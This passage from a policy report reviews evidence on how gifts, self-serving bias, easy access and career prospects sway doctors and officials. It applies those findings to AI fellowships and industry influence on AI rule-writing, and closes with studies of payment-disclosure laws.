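| All rounds | 34.2% | 67.9% | 21.2% |

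The products in the six-token row were so much worse that no sensible client could have preferred them, yet decision makers still bought them almost half the time after a gift. When decision makers bought for themselves in another version of the experiment, fewer than 5% did so. They were far more willing to repay a gift at someone else's expense than at their own, and officials are always spending on someone else's behalf.

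The decision makers strongly agreed that the producer had given the gift to influence them. When Malmendier and Schmidt paid them to estimate how often they had chosen what the client wanted, they answered 64.0% on average, and the true figure was 63.9%. Fifteen of the 24 admitted that the gifts had strongly affected their decisions, and five denied any influence. So reciprocity doesn't depend on self-deception. Doctors may find it easier to deceive themselves than these students did, because the choice between two similar statins is more debatable than the choice between two lotteries, and nobody pays doctors to assess their own behaviour accurately.

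Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that a gift creates a bond, so that the giver's welfare counts for more in the recipient's decisions. Openness doesn't obviously weaken this bond. In one version of their experiment, they told clients who could give a gift, whether it had arrived and which product the decision maker chose, and decision makers behaved much as before. Tripling the size of the gift reduced its effect, and decision makers chose the giver's product 50% of the time. Malmendier and Schmidt attribute this to people expecting such a generous gift from a producer and feeling less grateful for it.

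That last result may not hold elsewhere. In a field experiment by Falk, which they also describe, a charity sent letters to 10,000 potential donors. Enclosing a small gift raised the frequency of donations by 17%, and a large one raised it by 75%. The experiments are consistent only in showing that small gifts work, which is a problem for rules that allow anything below a set value. Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003) argued in *All Gifts Large and Small* that medicine should rethink such limits for this reason. Sah adds that a large gift may put the recipient on guard, while a small one seems too trivial to examine.

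The experiment is a limited model of government because the students earned about €12.50 for an hour's session, had no reputation to protect, and could not refuse the gift. The gift was also worth a tenth of the decision maker's fee for the round, a larger share of income than a sandwich is for a doctor. In the published version, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) concluded more cautiously that disclosure and limits on gift size "may be ineffective". In the American Economic Association's article *You owe me* (2017), Schmidt said that in some areas "we should indeed abolish" gifts.

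### Self-serving bias

Jason Dana and George Loewenstein argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2003 that much of industry's influence on doctors is unconscious. People with a stake in a question give more weight to evidence that favours their interests, and sincerely believe their conclusion is fair. Dana and Loewenstein relied largely on bargaining experiments that Loewenstein had run with Linda Babcock and others.

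In one set of experiments, pairs of students played the two sides in a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same case file, and both lost money if they failed to settle. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the file, with a bonus for a close guess. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed considerably higher than students playing the driver. They had no reason to exaggerate, so they apparently believed their own guesses.

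The researchers then varied when the students learned their roles. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle. Among pairs who learned them afterwards, only 6% failed, and their guesses were much closer together. The bias therefore arises mostly while people are reading and deciding which facts seem important, so someone who tries to be fair only afterwards is working from an already biased view of the facts.

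In a later experiment, the researchers described the bias to some of the students before they negotiated, but this did not bring the two sides' guesses closer together. The warned students expected their opponents, but not themselves, to be biased. Making students list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the proportion of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

Unlike these students, a fellow in a Senate office has not been told to argue for one side, so the fellow's stake in a sponsor's interests is probably weaker and the bias smaller. But the experiments suggest that an honest fellow whose sponsor opposes outside audits could read two estimates of what audits cost and find the higher one more convincing.

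Sah thinks that people's pride in their professionalism can make matters worse, because those who are confident of their self-control accept more conflicts of interest and try less hard to correct for them. Sah's example is from 2000, when executives of the largest accounting firms told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that professionalism kept their auditors objective. One of those firms, Arthur Andersen, was implicated in the Enron fraud a year later. A single scandal is weak evidence, and Andersen had many other reasons to go easy on a client. But the bargaining experiments also suggest that people's confidence in their own fairness is a poor guide to how fair they are.

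### The blind spot

The best-known figures on whether doctors think the drug industry influences them come from *Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001). It surveyed first- and second-year residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, in one university's internal medicine programme. Of the 105 who responded, out of 117, 61% said that promotions and contact with industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected.

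The residents' principles also had little effect on their behaviour. Thirteen thought it inappropriate to accept conference lunches and 18 thought the same about pens, but all of them had accepted these gifts. The residents judged whether a promotion was appropriate more by its cost than by its educational value.

Other surveys have found the same gap. In a survey of 1,038 German medical students reported by Fickweiler and colleagues, 24.6% expected gifts to influence their own future prescribing and 45.1% expected gifts to influence their classmates'. In a Canadian survey of 105 psychiatry trainees, those who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that talking to sales representatives did not affect prescribing. Gifts may lead people to justify accepting them, or people who feel immune may accept more, but the survey can't show which.

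None of this proves that any particular doctor is wrong. A resident can consistently say "I am not influenced, but some of my colleagues are." Given the prescribing records, the residents as a group were probably too confident, but the mistake is easy to make. The rise in prescribing that Carey, Lieber and Miller measured after a first payment was too small for a doctor to notice, and the doctor would have had a medical reason for every prescription. Officials have even less evidence to judge by, because most of them work on only a few rules and never see how they would have drafted one without the sponsor's course.

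Not all doctors deny being influenced. In a survey of 81 doctors at one Indian hospital, 61.7% thought that sales representatives affected their prescribing. Teaching may change what people accept, even if it can't correct their judgment. Fickweiler and colleagues include a small controlled trial in which 18 psychiatry residents who were taught about drug promotion later reported taking fewer office supplies and other non-educational gifts than 14 residents who were not. The trial relied on self-reports and did not examine the residents' prescriptions.

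A rule that asks officials to step aside when they feel biased will miss most of the people it is meant for, because they believe they are unaffected. Rules that apply to everyone are more likely to work, and may be easier to introduce than one would think. More than two-thirds of the medical residents in Steinman and colleagues' study supported institutional rules on dealings with industry, which makes sense if most of them thought other people needed the rules.

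### Familiarity and access

People also use whatever is easiest to reach. In a 2005 trial, Richard Adair and Leah Holmgren randomly assigned residents at one clinic to either use or not use its free drug samples. Residents who could use the samples chose heavily advertised drugs more often and were less likely to recommend over-the-counter drugs. Since both groups worked in the same clinic, the difference came mainly from access to the samples. Adair said the results contradicted the belief that samples are different from other marketing, according to Relias Media's *Samples effect residents’ drug prescribing habits*. Curiosity may explain some of the effect. A commentator in Psychiatric News' *Sample Availability May Affect Residents' Medication Choice* said residents want to use new drugs to learn about them.

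Convenient information works in much the same way, especially if the person using it can't easily check it. Fickweiler and colleagues cite a study in which 27 doctors often failed to notice false statements by sales representatives.

For officials, the closest equivalent of the sample cupboard is a list of people to call. When Travis Moore called a technology company about the cybersecurity bill, no gift was involved. An aide who has spent three days touring AI companies knows whom to ask about the next bill. The person who answers may be truthful and well informed, but will have a company's view of which problems matter. Officials could get a different view from independent experts who were just as easy to reach, as the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment once were. A gift ban or a public record of who paid for the tour would not change whom they call.

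### Career prospects

A sponsor may also be a future employer. This is the most ordinary of the causes, because it requires no unconscious bias, only a wish not to annoy them. Even an official who never thinks about a job while drafting rules may want to be known in the industry as reasonable.

Malmendier and Schmidt designed their experiment to exclude any hope of future reward, so it can't show this effect. The closest laboratory evidence they mention is a bribery game by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, in which one player could pay another, acting as an official, to do something that helped the briber and harmed everyone else. Bribery could last when the same two players kept meeting, but it fell significantly when the experimenters rotated the officials or added a chance of punishment. Economists have looked for the effect outside the laboratory by following regulators into their later jobs.

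Fellowships rotate by design, which may weaken a fellow's attachment to any one company contact but also make the industry's opinion matter more to the fellow. A fellow who leaves after a year needs a new job, and many who would like to stay in Congress can't. AI companies are obvious employers for people with their skills. A permanent post would remove much of that pressure, and so would barring sponsors from hiring fellows for a period after the fellowship.

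### Rosenbaum's case against the worry

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and national correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in three articles in May 2015 that medicine had become too suspicious of industry money. In *Reconnecting the Dots* (Rosenbaum, 2015), she said that some ties between doctors and companies may compromise science but that others had brought great benefits, and she called for "rational assessment" in place of outrage. In a passage quoted in Policy & Medicine's *Reconnecting the Dots* (2015), she accepted that the risk of bias has to be reduced and asked how to do so without losing the collaboration between doctors and companies.

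In her second article, *Understanding Bias*, Rosenbaum (2015) pointed out that tiredness, hunger, ideology, ambition and the memory of a patient who died all bias doctors, and that nobody can randomly assign doctors to these influences to see which matters most. Money may get more attention partly because people can count it. She also warned that evidence on small gifts does not show that larger sums have more influence, which fits Malmendier and Schmidt's result. Finally, she asked whether her opponents, the critics of industry, were too confident that they themselves were free of bias.

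In an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim, described in The New Republic, doctors read reports of trials of fictitious drugs. The reports were identical apart from the funding, and doctors rated the research as less rigorous when they thought industry had paid for it.

Rosenbaum argued mainly that suspicion drives away experts. Young researchers told her they worried about how any tie to industry would affect their careers, and she wrote that fear for her own credibility had discouraged her from accepting a consulting offer. She thought advisory panels might replace true experts with people "whose key asset is being conflict-free".

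Three former senior editors of the same journal, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015), replied within weeks in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* that Rosenbaum had misunderstood the point of the rules. The rules exist, they argued, because an outsider usually can't tell when money has swayed a doctor, not because it sways most doctors. This argument is hard to answer, and it is stronger for officials because they leave no prescribing records to check.

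From 1990 the journal barred people from writing editorials and review articles about companies in which they had a financial interest. Kassirer and Angell, who each later ran the journal under that policy, found it "sometimes difficult, but nearly always possible" to recruit excellent authors without conflicts. They gave no count, and they were defending their own policy, which their successor had weakened in 2002. Their experience is still better evidence of whether independent experts can be found than Rosenbaum's conversations with worried researchers. But there may be fewer AI experts who have never worked for or taken money from a vendor than there were cardiologists without industry ties.

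Roy Poses, a doctor, objected in Health Care Renewal's *Say It Ain't So* (2015) that Rosenbaum and the journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, demanded rigorous proof from people who wanted restrictions while taking the benefits of collaboration for granted. Drazen had offered two examples of those benefits, streptomycin in the 1940s and an Ebola vaccine. Poses replied that no Ebola vaccine had been licensed. American regulators approved one made by Merck in 2019, which supports Drazen's example, but the example concerns vaccine development and isn't evidence about the effects of free lunches.

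The most useful replies drew distinctions of this kind. The American Medical Student Association (AMSA) said that not every tie is valuable just because some collaboration is. Vikas Saini of the Lown Institute, a health care think tank, told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that companies and doctors might well work together on an early idea, but that a company should not help design a decisive trial from which it stands to make hundreds of millions. Steinbrook and colleagues accepted research support and genuine scientific consulting, but saw "no excuses" for gifts of meals, travel or lodging.

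Rosenbaum was right in 2015 that proof of harm to patients was scarce, but Mitchell and colleagues have since supplied some. They found that cancer doctors gave an inadvisable drug to more patients after recent payments from its maker. Rosenbaum's defence of collaboration is strongest when a company and a scientist make something that neither could make alone, and a tour of company offices for congressional aides produces nothing like that. Her worry about losing expertise is more relevant to AI. It is a reason to be careful about barring people who know the technology, but much less of a reason to let vendors pay their salaries and hotel bills.

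### Matching safeguards to causes

The experiments test only some of these safeguards directly. The rest of the table is inference from how each cause works.

| Cause | What sets it off | Safeguard that could reach it | Safeguard likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A gift from a known giver, even a small one | Banning the gift, or keeping the recipient from knowing who paid | Limits on value; disclosure alone |
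| Self-serving bias | Having a stake in the answer while reading the evidence | Recusal before the person sees the file; having staff write out the case against their own view | Warnings, pledges and good intentions |
| Blind spot | Judging one's own bias | Rules that apply to everyone, with somebody else deciding who has a conflict | Asking officials whether they feel influenced |
| Familiarity and access | One source being much easier to reach than others | Independent experts who are equally easy to reach | Gift bans; disclosure |
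| Career prospects | The chance of a job with the sponsor | Permanent public posts; a waiting period before sponsors can hire | Gift bans; rules that only keep sponsors out of selection |

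## How far the medical evidence applies to rule-writing

Gifts, a stake in the outcome, easy access and the hope of a job could sway officials for the same reasons they sway doctors, and working in government doesn't obviously remove those reasons. But a rule differs from a prescription in that many people work on it, opponents can argue against it in public, and the companies that pay often want different things from it. Some of these differences should weaken the influence of money, and others should strengthen it.

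### A prescription and a rule compared

| Feature | Prescribing | Rule-writing | Does the difference make influence likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One doctor | Drafters, lawyers, managers and legislators | Less likely in a vote; likelier where one person drafts and the rest defer |
| What they decide | Which product to use, and the choice goes on record | The wording of a text, usually with no record of who proposed it | Less likely, because a company can't see what its money achieved; also harder to detect |
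| Rival lobbies | Seldom present | Consumer groups, other industries, other vendors | Less likely, if the rivals know about the issue |
| Public scrutiny | Almost none | Published drafts, hearings, written comments | Less likely late in the process; little difference at the start |
| Paying firms | Usually one for each drug | Often several for each programme | Less likely where vendors disagree; likelier where they agree |

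A doctor who has had lunch with a sales representative can prescribe the drug that afternoon without anyone's approval, while an aide who has toured an AI company has to get an idea past a legislative director, a member of Congress and the committee's lawyers, and then win a majority of votes. These checks protect the rule from company influence only if the people involved can judge the idea for themselves, and offices take on AI fellows largely because they lack that expertise. When only one person in an office understands the subject, colleagues may hardly check that person's work.

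Drug companies monitor prescriptions, so they can see which doctors respond to payments and pay them more, as Grennan and colleagues found. An AI vendor has no comparable records of how each official influenced a rule. Nobody published who proposed the words "materially impacts" in California's purchasing rules, for example, and a vendor that paid for an official's course or trip would struggle to find out whether it had changed a clause. This uncertainty makes the spending a worse investment, but it also makes any success harder for critics to detect. They can compare a doctor's prescription with a cheaper generic drug, but they have no similar comparison to show that an official chose badly. Because a clause applies to every sale the rule covers, even a small chance of changing one may be worth a lot of money.

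A sales representative usually talks to a doctor with no opponent in the room, but AI companies have many opponents when rules are written. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI threatens and who might lobby an AI regulator. A rule skewed towards lawyers is no better than one skewed towards vendors, but these groups give officials a reason to hear more than one side. The sides are far from equal, though. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count by Cheng and Tanglis in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Rivals also can't answer arguments they don't know about, such as those a fellow makes in a private briefing to a senator.

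Public scrutiny also tends to start only after a rule has been drafted. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider the comments they receive, so an obvious favour to one company risks embarrassment. But one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, a policy executive at a European think tank, thought "the very early stage" might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. Fellows work at that stage, and courses and trips reach officials before it.

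A payment to promote a drug comes from the company that sells it, whereas five competing companies helped to fund the first AAAS AI fellows. A fellow therefore has no obvious reason to favour Google over Microsoft when both have paid, but might still favour their shared interests, such as avoiding costly audits. Each firm gets only part of the benefit of a friendlier rule, which weakens its reason to pay, but trade associations let firms share the cost. Dickinson draws on an older argument in economics that an industry with a lot at stake will organise, while members of the public, who each lose a little, will not.

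The features that protect rules work mostly on public, contested decisions late in the process. If so, the medical findings should apply best to technical drafting by one or two people, such as the definition of "low risk" in a purchasing manual, and worst to the main provisions of a widely reported bill.

### A committee of nine

A simple calculation illustrates how much a group vote protects against influence on individual members. Suppose nine committee members vote on an exemption that a vendor wants, and each is 50% likely to support it. The exemption needs five votes, so it passes 50% of the time. Now suppose sponsored trips or funded staff make three members 60% likely to support it, while the other six stay at 50%.

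| Yes votes from the three | Chance of this | Votes then needed from the other six | Chance the six supply them | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 5 or more | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 or more | 34.4% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 3 or more | 65.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 2 or more | 89.1% | 19.2% |

The last column adds up to about 58%, so shifting three people by ten points each has moved the outcome by eight points. If the vendor had influenced only one member, the exemption would pass about 53% of the time, because a single vote matters only when the other eight split evenly. If a doctor became ten points more likely to prescribe a drug, the decision would shift by the full ten points. The committee therefore dilutes influence but doesn't remove it.

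The calculation assumes that members vote independently, but members of real committees listen to each other. If the three persuaded the other six to become 60% likely as well, the exemption would pass 73% of the time. Or members may simply vote with their party, in which case shifting three of them a little would change nothing. The starting point matters too. If every member began 30% likely to support the exemption, it would pass about 10% of the time, and moving three of them to 40% would raise that to 14%.

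Writing the draft could matter much more than casting a vote. Suppose four of the nine members have no opinion and go along with whatever the draft contains, while each of the other five is 50% likely to want the exemption. If the draft leaves it out, supporters need all five members with opinions to add it, which happens 3% of the time. If the draft includes it, opponents need all five to remove it, so it survives 97% of the time. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the draft accounts for the whole difference. The assumptions are extreme, since members with no opinion can ask somebody for advice, but that person may well be the aide who wrote the text.

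### Donors, interest groups and future employers

The best experiment on money and access to officials concerns campaign donations. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, emailed 191 House offices to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. These were the offices of every member of one party who had not yet sponsored the bill. All the attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It told the rest that the attendees were constituents. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, then compared the seniority of the people the offices offered for the meetings.

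| Most senior person offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or anyone above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anybody at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors got no more meetings than constituents did, but they met with more senior people. The percentages are based on small numbers. In the first row, eight of 64 offices offered the donors a member or chief of staff, against three of 127 for constituents. Kalla and Broockman estimate that differences as large as those in the first two rows would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The emails did not say that the visitors had given to that particular member, so the offices may have responded in the hope of a donation. They may also have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, a possibility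 that Kalla and Broockman acknowledge.

The experiment shows little about what the meetings achieved. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and it never came to a vote. Most earlier research on campaign money was also inconclusive. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review by Ansolabehere and others, in which over three-quarters of the studies were inconclusive or found the opposite effect. They blame a problem that also affects research on doctors. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes money look more influential than it is, but they may also give most to politicians who are wavering, which hides its effect.

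A House office gives up scarce time when it offers donors half an hour with its chief of staff. On the sponsored trips to San Francisco and Austin, senior aides gave companies two or three days. Companies on such trips don't need to donate to get access, because the trip provides it.

Access could matter because of what staff learn from it. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 congressional offices. They estimated how many people in their own districts supported each of five proposals, including the repeal of Obamacare (*How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, Columbia Magazine). The study found that the aides systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions, and that those who relied more heavily on conservative and business groups for policy information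 had more distorted views than the rest.

This fits the idea that people's judgment follows their most convenient sources, but causation in the link with business groups might be reversed, since an aide who already thinks voters dislike regulation may prefer to hear from businesses. The 91 offices are only about a sixth of the 535 in Congress, and the ones that answered may not be typical. The survey involved no payments, and the aides were estimating public opinion, not drafting law. The survey still undermines the assurance Senate offices gave in 2023 that a senator sets the direction and staff carry it out, because senators depend on staff to tell them what the public wants, and staff often get it wrong.

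The closest government equivalent to prescribing records is patent office records, because each examiner decides many similar applications and the files show both the decisions and the firms that applied. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in a 2018 study that Wei and colleagues cite on movement between government and industry, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Some of that could be harmless, since a firm might hire the examiners who best understand its technology. But it is also what one would expect if officials avoid annoying a possible employer, and it did not involve gifts or courses.

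An examiner's work is more like a doctor's than a rule-writer's, because examiners repeatedly decide individual applications. The study therefore supports the view that officials are as susceptible as doctors when their jobs are similar. The evidence on federal judges who took Henry Manne's economics course is harder for sceptics to dismiss. Appeals judges hear both sides, vote in panels and publish their reasons, yet their rulings apparently still shifted after the course.

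### Research on capture in AI policy

Several researchers have studied regulatory capture in AI policy directly. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people or groups in January and February 2024, before the United States or the European Union began enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers gave each a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

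The most common answer, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in ten, and control over what officials know in nine. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important at the time. These answers are the beliefs of well-placed people, some of whom Wei and colleagues found through personal referrals, so they don't show how much any of these routes changed a policy. They do suggest that a gift ban aimed at meals and hotel rooms would miss most of what worried the interviewees.

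Most of the 17 people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in 2024. Capture is hard to judge partly because, under the study's definition, it requires both industry influence and an outcome that goes against the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI rules. Cancer doctors can consult a guideline that advises against denosumab for certain patients, but no such guideline exists for an AI bill. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a fellow's influence and still disagree about whether it did harm.

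The interviews contain a little direct testimony on funded staff. An academic who has worked on AI in several sectors said that some government jobs have no budget, or depend on outside money, and that companies can fill the gap. The former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise in an office made it less likely to support "the most extreme" kinds of regulation. That could be useful if the experts stopped their offices from proposing rules that would not work. But the same staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better. An office that hires a technologist may get better at such arguments but spend more time on them, and less on wider questions about who should bear the risks.

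*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and jobs for former officials to the funding of research and education, and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on judgment. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The count also depends on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that team members had collected because they concerned capture, but in 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters.

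Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is also broader than Wei and colleagues' definition, because it counts tactics such as lobbying or exaggerating what AI can do, whether or not a bad rule resulted. The list is useful as a catalogue of what reporters notice. Reporters seldom notice who paid for a legislative aide, so limited news coverage of fellowships would not show that they are unimportant.

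In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After they removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, 2,664 comments remained. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited and checked samples by hand.

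In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, including companies, civil society groups and universities.

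Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear of capture through information. But companies may leave the detailed argument to trade associations, which often speak for them and cited laws and other legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. A company that has briefed an agency's staff in person may also see no need to cite sources in a public comment. The study can't test either idea. It also can't show whether citations influenced anybody, because many of the proposals have not yet become rules.

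Research on other kinds of regulation shows that comments do influence rules, but that their influence is easy to overestimate. Tran and colleagues describe work by Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence over the final rule. They also describe a 2026 study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which the binding text did not change about two-thirds of the times that an agency cited a comment. Love thinks that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. An agency's mention of a vendor's argument is therefore weak evidence that the argument changed the rule.

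None of this research measures how a funded fellow, course or trip affected an AI rule, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that does so has come to light. Such a study would be hard to do well. The AAAS has placed about six AI fellows a year, far fewer than the hundreds of federal judges who took Manne's course. An office that wants an AI fellow is probably already working on AI bills, so it would differ from other offices even without one. The fairest comparison would be with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one, followed over several years, but researchers would still have to decide how to score the bills.

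### Which way the money pushes

Drug companies want doctors to prescribe more of their drug, so researchers know which effect to look for. Most critics assume that AI vendors' money buys weaker rules. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees agreed that this was the main danger, and mentioned exemptions for particular companies, a shift of duties from developers onto the businesses that use their models, and no regulation at all.

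Under an older theory, a funded official might serve the funder by writing a stricter rule. Dickinson repeats the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, and warns that new AI rules would entrench the largest companies, which can afford to comply. The former congressional staffer described a plausible version to Wei and colleagues, in which a big company wants the law to require what it already does so that its competitors have to pay for it too.

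There is little evidence that AI companies are using rules to keep out competitors. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules for this purpose in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. Only three of the 17 interviewees in 2024 discussed AI companies using policy against competitors. One of them doubted that rules could keep anybody out of a business where training a single model might cost a billion dollars, since a company with that much to spend can also pay for compliance. That argument is sound for the few developers at the frontier, but weaker for small firms that build products on other companies' models, because the cost of an audit might keep them out of the market.

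Vendors also use money against each other. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts how Google dismissed the work of a critical nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle funded it and stood to gain from damage to Google. Critics make the same argument about funding and bias in Google's own grants. An official who learned about the industry from a group like that might support tougher rules, at least for Google. Similarly, Meta's fellowship in British departments promotes open models over its rivals' closed ones.

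When funders disagree, their influence may partly cancel out, but probably only on the points that divide them. On state AI laws, for example, the trade association behind the Austin trip and its members wanted the same thing, and no funder on the other side helped host the trip. Even so, the draft bill includes compulsory audits, which shows that a united industry doesn't get everything it asks for.

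Some philanthropic funders want stricter rules. Horizon's critics, for example, expected it to lead to licensing of AI companies, at the expense of work on bias and privacy. One of the grantmakers Wei and colleagues interviewed described a "battle for the soul of AI regulation" between such goals. A funder may change which harms the rules address without much changing how strict they are overall, and a study that only scored rules as strict or lenient would miss this.

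Training that teaches officials to demand better evidence might also push them toward delaying regulation, whoever pays for it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that insisting on strong proof before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same demand to delay rules for years. They note that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or software companies. An October 2024 update added a note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

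The undisclosed ties of five authors don't make the article wrong, and plenty of people without such ties agree with it. Governor Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues want evidence too, and think governments should begin with rules that force companies to produce it. But their argument suggests another way to interpret the econometrics trial in Pakistan. For AI, the cost of complying with a rule is often easier to estimate than the harm the rule prevents, so officials trained to trust only strong proof might reasonably hesitate to regulate, which would suit many vendors.

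## Disclosure: does reporting the money help?

Disclosure is the simplest of the rules that make companies produce information. Someone reports who paid whom, how much and for what, and nothing else has to change. That makes disclosure easy to follow and easy to agree on, but it doesn't stop the payments.

Disclosure could still help in three ways. Officials might turn down money they would not want published. The people an official advises might trust the advice less once they know who paid. And reporters, researchers and watchdog groups might find patterns that no single office could see. A rule can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a doctor who expects publicity may refuse a lunch even if no patient ever looks it up.

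### Whether publicity deters payments

The best test of deterrence is Massachusetts's disclosure law, which took effect in July 2009. The payment data went online in November 2010. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, compared prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states over 48 months. After the law took effect, the Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states. The change began before anyone could look up a doctor's payments, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused it by reacting to the data. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their habits to avoid appearing biased.

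UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes a slightly smaller sample of doctors from academic medical centres, puts the decline at about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions. Generic prescriptions did not rise to make up the difference, so some patients apparently got no prescription. The law also had less effect on drugs that had been on the market for a year or less, although fewer sales visits should have affected those drugs most if the visits mainly informed doctors. The article also reports that the doctors who took the most money did not change their prescribing significantly. This fits poorly with the published paper, which attributes the decline to heavy prescribers of brand-name drugs, because the best-paid doctors also prescribed more of the marketed drugs than average.

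A second study of the same law found a much larger effect. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used one large insurer's claims to compare doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border. According to Medical Xpress's *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020), prescriptions of branded statins fell by 46 to 54%, branded antidepressants by 50 to 56% and branded antipsychotics by 31 to 32%.

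Disclosure alone is unlikely to explain those figures. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that a first payment raised patient numbers by about 2%, so even a law that ended every payment would probably not halve prescriptions. Prescriptions for generic drugs also fell, although their makers seldom pay doctors. Guo and colleagues conjecture that doctors began to monitor themselves and diagnosed less freely, but the cause could also be something else particular to Massachusetts or the insurer's customers. The same law restricted some gifts and meals in Massachusetts, so neither study isolates the effect of disclosure. The review *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* describes an analysis of earlier state databases in which doctors hardly switched from brand-name drugs to generics.

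Who can read the reports seems to matter a great deal. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) examined $316 million in payments that 12 drug companies made across the country between 2009 and 2011. Ten of the companies had released their data because of legal action, so the researchers could see payments even in states with no disclosure law. Three states (Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont) made the reports public. Three others and the District of Columbia collected reports but kept them confidential, and payments there looked no different from payments in states that required no disclosure.

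In the three states with public reports, doctors who took less than $100 received less than similar doctors elsewhere, but doctors who took more than $100 received more. Meals and speaking fees fell while consulting fees rose. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that publicity makes doctors reluctant to take money, so a company has to offer more to the ones it still wants and stops paying those who aren't worth the higher amount. With only three such states, other differences between them and the rest could account for some of the pattern.

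In 2014, federal law extended publication of industry payments to doctors to every state. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) tracked $100 million in payments for 16 diabetes brands and found no significant change, on average, after the data went online. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for heavy prescribers. But a study that measures changes only from publication would miss part of the effect if doctors elsewhere reacted earlier, as those in Massachusetts did.

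Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had public reports, with neighbouring states where publication was new. Relative to those two states, the average neighbour had almost 900 fewer doctors a year accepting meals from four large companies. The main analysis found no clear change in travel payments, although some later checks found fewer doctors taking trips. Each comparison uses only 16 yearly observations. By contrast, *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found more payments to orthopaedic surgeons after the law, mostly for food and drink, but a lower median value.

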